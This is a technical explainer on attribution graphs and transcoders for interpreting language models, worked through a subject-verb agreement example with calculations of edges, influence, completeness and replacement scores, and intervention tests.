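3. At each layer and position, add an error term to the reconstruction:

error = original MLP output − reconstructed MLP output

The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original. Both models start with the same embeddings and use the same attention weights, so their first-layer attention heads produce the same output. The first dictionary therefore receives the same input as the first MLP, and its reconstruction plus the error term equals that MLP's output. The second layer then starts from the same values in both models, and so on up to the prediction.

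Freezing these values leaves the features' activation functions as the only nonlinear steps. One feature's direct effect on the input to another is then linear, so each connection can have an exact weight.

### Why an exact match proves little

The error terms guarantee the match for any dictionary, however bad. Even a dictionary whose features were never active would give a match, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP.

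Small error terms are better evidence but not conclusive, because a dictionary learns to produce the right outputs on typical text and may do so by a different mechanism from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder can't show. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter explanation gives the right answer but is wrong about the mechanism. The same could happen with number if several layers in turn strengthen the plural signal at "keys", since a cross-layer transcoder might show a single early feature that writes to all of them.

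The local model is also tied to its prompt. If a researcher changed "keys" to "key", the local model would still use the attention weights and error terms from the plural sentence. It can therefore respond to a change differently from the original model, and researchers test for this by altering features and comparing the effects.

Error terms can also hide the mechanism. If the dictionary fails to capture the plural signal at "keys", the error term there carries it. An error term has no label and nothing in the graph explains its value, so the graph doesn't show where the signal came from. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a request for malware in scrambled capitals, error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, and they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

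### Newer dictionaries and tools

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, gives the same 50% match for cross-layer transcoders. The bigger change since March 2025 is that other researchers can now use these methods on open models.

Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open library that computes graphs with existing transcoders for several model families, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses a set for Qwen-3 with 163,840 features per layer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which has autoencoders and per-layer transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion). On a test prompt, McDougall and colleagues confirmed that cross-layer transcoders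 gave sparser graphs than per-layer ones, and that skip connections helped both designs.

Training a new cross-layer transcoder has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library used to train one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. The transcoder has 65,536 features for each of the model's 16 layers, and its decoders alone must contain about 18 billion numbers, far more than the model itself. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

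Draye and colleagues report that their dictionaries for this model and GPT-2 explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8. This score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the input words rather than to error terms. It is measured on local replacement models, so a score of 0.8 does not mean the full replacement model gets 80% of tokens right.

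### Are features better than neurons?

Dictionaries require a lot of compute and are imperfect, so they are only worth using if they improve on the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting every neuron below an activation threshold to zero and treating the rest as features, using a range of thresholds. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons.

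Arora and colleagues object that this is a weak way to use neurons, because it selects them by how active they are rather than by how much they affect the output. They instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the agreement gap, using subject-verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues. These include simple subjects ("The parents"), subjects followed by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") and two kinds of relative clause. For each kind of sentence, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs, with all other neurons set to their averages.

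In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the agreement gap. Removing only those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again came close to autoencoder features.

The result depended on which values counted as neurons and on the attribution method. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before its last matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but relevance patching eliminated the difference.

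The neurons also matched the expected steps of agreement. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in the middle layers and tended to encode the noun's number. One was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the last layers and tended to encode the verb's number. But circuits of this kind are still hard to read. Even after the search was narrowed to 1,000 neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's performance.

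The two studies don't contradict each other. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a few active units can replace all the MLPs on general text, while Arora and colleagues measured how many units must keep their real values to preserve one behavior. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoders, not with the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the missing comparison in October 2026, using per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, usually about 50, and treated a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. The results varied by test:

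| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Matching the model's output probabilities | Neurons, after training a small correction |
| Detecting common concepts | Neurons, or equal |
| Having a feature for a specific two-word phrase | Transcoders, by far |
| Clear meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
| Clear meaning at weaker activations | Transcoders |
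| Replacement score | Depended on the transcoder |

The correction is a single matrix applied to the output of the remaining neurons. The neurons did badly without it, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. The corrected neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

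Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but are much rarer in early layers. The other features are less reliable. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 when positive and negative values are counted separately.

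Features that don't match a neuron can still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in one of its layers, and the transcoder combines neurons into cleaner features for "red". This suggests that, for agreement, the choice of units may matter less in the late layers, where the model selects a verb, than in the early layers, where Pythia seems to build its plural signal. This is only a guess, because Shabalin and Piotrowski's case studies covered other tasks, such as addition and line breaks.

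Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In two of them, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least like any neuron. The researchers suggest that these cross-layer connections may not reflect what the model does. But some of this pattern could come from the transcoders' design, since a neuron can write only to its own layer's output.

### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which reads the residual stream without a sparse dictionary. It lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. The method measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer and averages the result over a thousand prompts. It then passes the vector through that average and the unembedding.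 When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although the model wrote neither word.

The lens only finds concepts that match a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. It might show "are" getting stronger from layer to layer at "cabinet", but it would not show which components moved the plural information there from "keys".

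## Computing an attribution graph for one sentence

An attribution graph describes what happens in the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the embedding of each input token, each active feature at each position, an error node wherever the dictionary failed to reconstruct part of an MLP's output, and the outputs the researcher wants to explain. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on a later one.

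Ameisen and colleagues compute the graph in these steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Run the model and its dictionaries on the prompt and list the features that are active at each position.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators, and run a backward pass from the output. This gives the direct effect of every earlier node on it.
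4. Run another backward pass from each active feature, usually starting with those that matter most to the output. Each pass fills one row of a matrix of direct effects.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.

With about a hundred active features per position, "The keys to the cabinet" would have about 500 feature nodes and up to 125,000 edges between them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the backward passes to the 7,500 most influential features. In that study, computing a graph took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a browser version of circuit-tracer on the website Neuronpedia and noted that the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model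 took.

### Choosing the output to explain

By default, the library from Hanna and colleagues computes attributions for the ten most probable next tokens, or for fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", the graph would mix the contributions to "are" with the contributions to "were", "in" and other likely tokens.

Explaining "are" alone is better, but much of what raises its logit has nothing to do with number. Suppose that four features are active. P marks plural nouns, S marks singular nouns, V promotes plural verbs, and N promotes any verb at the end of a subject. Their direct effects on the logits, with invented numbers, are:

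| Feature | Effect on "are" | Effect on "is" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (any verb) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| V (plural verb) | 1.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| P (plural noun) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| S (singular noun) | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Total | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

In a graph for "are", N would be the most important feature, although it doesn't help the model choose between the two verbs. In a graph for the difference, N's direct effect is zero. The difference is also the agreement gap, so the edges into it explain the quantity the researcher measured. Hanna and colleagues' library can trace back from such a difference.

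For a single token, the standard method subtracts the average unembedding vector from that token's own. This removes anything that raises every logit equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. But N raises the logits of verbs and not of other words, so most of its effect would remain after the subtraction.

Taking the difference doesn't remove everything unrelated to number. If V can become active only with a signal that a verb is coming, N may send input to V and so appear in the graph. A researcher could find such features by making a second graph for "The key to the cabinet" and looking for features that appear in both.

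### What an edge measures

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge weight = activation of s × linear weight from s to t

The linear weight is the change in t's input for each unit of s's activation, counting only paths that don't pass through another feature. To reach V at "cabinet", the plural signal from P at "keys" has to go through attention. Suppose one head at "cabinet" gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.8. The head's output-value matrices transform the vector that P writes, and the result has a dot product of 0.625 with V's encoder vector. The linear weight through this head is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If P has an activation of 4, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

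A real edge sums all such paths, including those through several heads in turn. With a cross-layer transcoder, the sum also includes what P writes at each layer before V reads from the residual stream. Heads are not nodes, so the edge shows that plural information reached "cabinet" but not which head carried it or why that head attended to "keys".

A single backward pass covers all these paths at once. It starts with V's encoder vector at the place where V reads the residual stream, then runs back through the attention heads and the residual stream. It stops at the MLPs because effects that pass through an MLP belong to other feature nodes. The result is a vector at each earlier layer and position. The edge from a source is the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote there: the activation times the decoder vector for a feature, the embedding for a token, or the error vector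 for an error node.

Attribution patching estimates every component's total effect on the output from a single backward pass. An attribution graph needs one backward pass for each target, but the direct effects it computes are exact for the local replacement model.

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold, apart from any fixed offsets in the dictionary:

input to t = sum of all edges into t

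This works because, with the attention weights and denominators frozen, the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the embedding, features and errors. The encoder's dot product with the residual stream therefore equals the sum of its dot products with each contribution.

### A worked example

The graph below uses the same invented numbers for P, S and V. It leaves out N, which has no direct effect on the difference and which we assume has no effect on V. The singular feature S has a bigger role here than such a feature usually would, because real models mainly mark the plural.

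P is active at "keys", while S and V are active at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. An error node also sends input to V. For simplicity, each feature's activation equals its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

| From | To | Calculation | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "keys" | P | | 4.0 |
| Token "cabinet" | S | | 2.0 |
| P | V | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| S | V | 2 × (−0.25) | −0.5 |
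| Error node | V | | 0.5 |
| V | Output difference | 2 × 1.2 | 2.4 |
| P | Output difference | 4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| S | Output difference | 2 × (−0.4) | −0.8 |

V's input is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, so its activation is 2.0. The output difference is 2.4 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, which gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of "are".

If a researcher removes P, V's input becomes −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and V turns off. Only S still affects the output, and the difference falls to −0.8, so the graph predicts "is" by about 2 to 1. P's direct edge to the output is only 0.8, but removing P lowers the difference by 3.2 because P also supplies the input that V needs.

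The original model might respond differently, because this calculation keeps the error node at 0.5. The graph for the plural sentence also only has nodes for features active on that sentence, so the result doesn't show how the model handles "The key to the cabinet", where a singular feature might be active at "key".

### Adding up influence over all paths

A node's direct effect on the output understates its importance if the node also acts through other nodes, as P does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also calculate an influence score that counts every path to the output. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values for all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming weights add up to one.

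For the output difference, the absolute values are 2.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 4.0, so the shares are 0.6 for V and 0.2 each for P and S. For V, the total is 3.0, so P's share is 2/3, and S and the error node have 1/6 each. P gets all its input from "keys", and S from "cabinet".

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. P reaches the output directly with a strength of 0.2 and through V with a strength of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, so its influence is 0.6. The full results are:

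| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.6 | | | 0.6 |
| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | | 0.6 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.1 | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | 0.1 | | 0.1 |
| Token "keys" | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Token "cabinet" | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Real graphs have far too many paths to list, so the calculation uses matrices. Let A be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the one-step paths, A² adds up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is

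B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The formula holds because multiplying I − A by I + A + A² + … cancels everything except I. The sum has a natural end because information only flows forward and the graph has no loops. In this example, A⁴ is already zero. When a graph explains several outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows of B, weighted by the probability of each output.

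Influence has no sign, so S has an influence of 0.3 even though it pushes toward "is". Removing S would raise the output difference from 2.4 to 3.8. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. Here, that would give S no influence and remove the attractor from the analysis. Absolute values are therefore better for studying agreement errors, as long as the researcher checks the signs of the original edges.

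### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens instead of unexplained errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens:

replacement score = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.9.

The completeness score instead looks at each node's immediate inputs. For every node with incoming edges, it takes the share that doesn't come from error nodes, and then averages these shares weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. In the example, V gets 5/6 of its input from features, and the other nodes have no error input:

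completeness score = (1 + 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.6 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.96

The replacement score is stricter because an error early in a path counts against all the later steps in that path. Suppose that half of P's input came from another error node instead of "keys". The replacement score would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, but the completeness score would fall only from 0.96 to 0.84. The edges from P to V and to the output would still count as fully explained in the completeness score, although half of the plural signal would have no known origin.

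The difference can be larger in practice. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a language model, then made graphs with a cross-layer transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only about 0.06. Someone who looked only at completeness could easily have missed that the transcoder no longer fit the model.

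Dictionaries can also get better at reproducing the model's predictions without improving the replacement score. In a joint review by several interpretability groups on Neuronpedia, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues describe training GPT-2 transcoders directly to make the full replacement model match the original's output. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

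Both scores depend on which output the graph explains. If the example graph explained "are" alone and N got all its input from tokens, the replacement score would be about 0.95 instead of 0.9. The features would not explain number any better, but N's large contribution would make the error node look less important. Published scores mostly come from ordinary next-token predictions, so they may be a poor measure of how well the same dictionaries capture agreement.

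### Pruning

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence, usually 80%. It then does the same for edges, usually with a threshold of 98%. An edge's score is its share of the target's input times the target's influence on the output, so a large edge into an unimportant feature gets a low score. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

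They report that the default settings typically reduce the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the same thresholds reduced a graph of a 14-turn conversation from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, which is still too much for a person to read in full.

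Pruning more aggressively makes a graph easier to read but less complete, because a removed node counts as an error when researchers recalculate the scores. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

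Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to work with but lowers completeness by 0.17. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the removed nodes did. In the invented agreement graph, V and P together have 75% of the influence of the four internal nodes. A threshold of 80% would also keep S, but a threshold of 70% would remove it. The smaller graph, with a replacement score of 0.6, would still show why the model produced "are", but not that "cabinet" had pushed it toward a singular verb.

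Pruning also changes the mix of features in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that closely match a single neuron make up at most a third of the nodes there. Tighter pruning lowers their share further, leaving mostly features that vary from one training run to another. In the last third of the layers, features that closely match a single neuron make up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, and pruning hardly changes this. The early part of an agreement graph may therefore depend more on the particular transcoder than the part near the verb.

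Training a sparser dictionary also makes the graph smaller, but combining this with pruning worked best in the tests for the Neuronpedia review. The review suggests training a dictionary with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

The influence matrix also gives the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output. In the invented graph, two-step paths have a total strength of 0.4 and three-step paths 0.5, so the average length is about 2.6 steps. Ameisen and colleagues used this measure and both scores to compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model. The path lengths below are for an analogy about capital cities, and the scores are for a sentence that begins "Examiner interviews are available via".

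| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of graph are almost equally complete at each step, but their replacement scores differ widely. The longer paths in the per-layer transcoder graph could explain most of this difference. If about 80% of each node's input comes from features or tokens, about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence remains after 2.3 steps. For per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both results are close to the actual scores, though the match is partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

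Per-layer graphs have longer paths partly because of chains like the seven-step Copenhagen one, in which the same signal gets stronger over several layers. In many models, including this one, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal of constant size would become relatively weaker after each rescaling. If one layer's dictionary lacks the feature for its step, the chain breaks and the researcher can't follow it back to the word.

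In the Neuronpedia review, cross-layer transcoders generally got better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. Adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 reduced their reconstruction error but did not clearly improve their replacement scores.

For agreement, it is probably better to start with a cross-layer graph, because fewer steps have to be right for the explanation to reach "keys". But a cross-layer graph can't show which layers strengthen the plural signal, so anyone who wants to know that would also need a per-layer graph.

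### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has several features that do the same job on a given prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", they found three features on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. They combined the three into a supernode because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D and all three features promoted the same later nodes.

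They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on the question. Ideally the members of a group promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. Some members can also have other meanings. One feature in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on the athlete's name.

To find the strength of an edge between two groups, they average the shares that the target group's members receive from the source group. Members that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more:

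edge between groups = sum of (outside share × share from source group) / sum of outside shares

Suppose a group has two plural-verb features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from plural-noun features. The second gets 75% of its input from the first and 25% from plural-noun features. The edge from the plural-noun group is (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.53. A simple average would give about 0.43, because it would count the second verb feature's input from the first as if it came from outside the group.

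The formula is exact, but the analyst chooses the groups, and that choice can change the explanation. In the invented graph, an analyst might combine P and S into a group called "noun number". Their direct effects on the output, 0.8 and −0.8, would then cancel, and the group would seem to have no direct effect. Keeping them separate shows that the two nouns have opposite effects on the verb. Another analyst might put every feature active on "keys" into a single "plural noun" group, including some that respond to locks or metal objects. That group would have a strong edge to V even if only one of its members encoded number.

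Labels cause similar problems. In Gemma-2 2B's published graph for "The keys on the cabinet", an analyst could reasonably call a feature that is active at the end of plural subjects either "plural noun" or "plural subject". The second label is the stronger claim, because it implies that the model has identified which noun is the subject. One sentence is not enough to decide between them.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but found no method that worked for all their examples. They also chose not to score their final diagrams, because a low score would not necessarily mean a bad explanation. The diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Readers have to judge whether the groups make sense.

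*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces a graph more systematically, typically to 30 to 50 named supernodes. The completeness and replacement scores count only the grouped features as explained, so leaving out an important feature lowers them. The paper also compares interventions on a labeled group with interventions on the same number of random ungrouped features from the same layers. Such a test could show whether a "plural noun" group affects the verb more than random features do, but not whether "plural noun" is the right name for the group.

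## Testing a graph against the model it describes

An attribution graph for "The keys to the cabinet" describes the local replacement model, which matches the original on that prompt by construction. Its implications for the original model are hypotheses, which researchers test by intervening on features. For example, if the graph has an edge from a plural-noun feature at "keys" to a plural-verb feature at "cabinet", suppressing the first feature in the original model should weaken the second and shrink the agreement gap.

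### Changing a feature in the original network

The original network has no features, so a researcher changes one through what it contributes to an MLP's output. The dictionary supplies the feature's activation on the prompt and its decoder vector. To multiply the activation by M, the researcher adds the difference to the real output:

new MLP output = original MLP output + (M − 1) × activation × decoder vector

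M = 0 removes the feature, M = 2 doubles it, and M = −1 turns its contribution into the opposite.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so a researcher who changes the feature and adds the resulting change at each layer as the model runs can count part of the effect twice. Suppose the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's output in the original model is a response to layer 2. Changing layer 2's output then already changes layer 3's output, and the researcher adds the feature's layer 3 change on top.

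Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute all the changed MLP outputs in that range from the unaltered run, and hold the MLPs at those values. After that range, the model runs normally. The change can't further affect the MLP outputs inside the range, so any further effects come from the later layers of the original model.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, layer by layer, so they can respond to the patch. This captures more of a feature's total effect. But the responses come from the dictionary rather than the original MLPs, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding, so constrained patching is the better test of a graph.

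Part of the test is almost certain to succeed whether or not the graph is accurate. The researchers keep the attention weights fixed, as the graph does, so a direct edge is just the linear effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder. If the patching range ends where the second feature reads the residual stream, the predicted drop in that feature's activation is guaranteed. Seeing the plural-verb feature weaken after suppressing the plural-noun feature is therefore weak evidence for the graph. Stronger evidence would be a drop that carries on to later features and affects the choice of verb. Because the attention weights are fixed, the test also misses any effect on where the heads attend.

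### Why analysts steer past zero

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph is right.

For example, suppose two features each contribute 2 to a plural signal of 4, and the analyst has found only one. Zeroing it leaves a signal of 2, which may be enough to keep "are" ahead. Setting it to −2 brings the signal to 0. But if the analyst had found both features, reversing them would give a signal of −4, which the model might never produce on real text. The right scaling factor depends on how much of the mechanism is missing, which the analyst doesn't know.

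In practice, researchers choose the factor by trial. In the acronym example, where the model has to produce "DAG", the group that promotes an A in second place had a single feature. Reversing that feature had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required a factor of −5.

Interventions can still give specific results. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model's output was 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but it produced 91. The experiments support the claim that the model has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but they don't support every detail of the explanation.

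An intervention can also change the answer without removing any relevant information. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons that helped a small Qwen model answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because the values were nearly the same for every question. A "plural noun" group could pass a steering test the same way, by supplying something that every noun phrase needs. Swapping in the group's values from "The key to the cabinet" would reveal this.

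### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring the change in the model's output. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation did.

They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Squaring it gives 0.52, so one ranking accounts for about half the variation in the other. Influence is therefore a good guide to which connections to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any particular connection is real. The comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative, so whether a feature favors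 "are" or "is" needs a separate test. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable fidelity in a related test on an image generator with per-layer transcoders.

A third test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how their internal vectors shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted shift is r times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is c, then

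normalized squared error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is exactly 0.4. The two averages are therefore consistent with a prediction that is about as long as the real shift but points 37 degrees away from it. They are also consistent with a prediction at the same angle that is only 60% as long as the real shift.

The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction got worse gradually, but the size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model lacks the normalization step that would rescale its vectors in response to a change.

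These results support a path across one or two layers reasonably well, including the rough size of its effects. For a path from an early layer at "keys" to a late layer at "cabinet", the graph gives at best the general direction, and its edge weights are not reliable measurements. Reliability depends on how many layers a path spans rather than how many edges it has, since a cross-layer graph might connect "keys" to "are" with only two edges that span most of the network. An analyst should test such a path link by link and from end to end.

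### Signals with no visible source

An error node can carry the plural signal without showing where it came from. In the joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues report that they often couldn't trace the important circuits because there were so many error nodes.

Larger dictionaries help, because some errors come from concepts that have no feature yet, but the gains shrink as the dictionary grows. For a more direct check, the researcher can use a minimal pair, replacing the error vector at "keys" with the one from "The key to the cabinet" and measuring the agreement gap. A large shift would mean that the error node carries number. The researcher would then know where the missing part of the explanation is, but not how it works.

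### Features that matter because they are inactive

Standard graphs show only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature that something else has turned off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so a graph for a question that the model answers doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

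The same could happen with agreement. Suppose a singular-verb feature is active at "cabinet" by default and the plural signal from "keys" turns it off. Part of the preference for "are" then comes from the absence of this feature, which has no node in the plural graph. The feature does appear in the graph for "The key to the cabinet", so the analyst can add it to the plural graph and see what suppresses it. Without a suitable second prompt, finding such a feature is much harder, because a dictionary can have tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for those that a single ablation would activate, but leave this for future work.

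### Choosing the layer that looks best

Constrained patching requires choosing the layer where the patched range ends. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Choosing the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. It also means a graph can pass the test even if it is wrong about where in the model something happens.

It is better to predict the layer from the graph before measuring the effect. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Their effect should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the patched range extends further, because the patch then stops the later features from responding. Checking the shape of that curve is a stricter test than checking only its highest point. For agreement, a researcher could also choose the layer using some noun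 pairs, measure the effect on others, and run the same search on random features for comparison.

### Cross-layer features that skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can leave out a step that the model performs. The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them with AND.

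A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. In the real network, the second layer computes that answer from the two XORs, and a per-layer transcoder recovered this step.

The training penalty encourages the shortcut. An active feature in an early layer can write to later layers with little added penalty, because the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one vector. If the feature writes equally to nine layers, that length is only three times what it would be for one layer. Activating separate features in the later layers would usually increase the penalty more.

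Real language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the top prediction to features in the first two layers.

For example, Gemma-2 2B has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering them negatively changed the prediction to "selling". In a made-up license, the same steering made forms such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, where the prediction looked like pure memorization. A cross-layer graph for agreement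 might similarly connect "keys" almost directly to "are" and leave out a general step for plural subjects.

The evidence from real models is inconclusive because nobody knows their true circuits. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be right about the license. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of whether it does so on the toy network. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two networks can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. Another reader said the license example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the training penalty makes such misses likely and that they were working on more examples.

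Their preferred fix, which they hadn't tested, is to penalize the decoder for each layer separately. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. For now, the best check is to compare both kinds of graph and then block the disputed step in the original model. If the model no longer gets number agreement right when a later layer can't read what an earlier one computed, a graph that omits that step is wrong.

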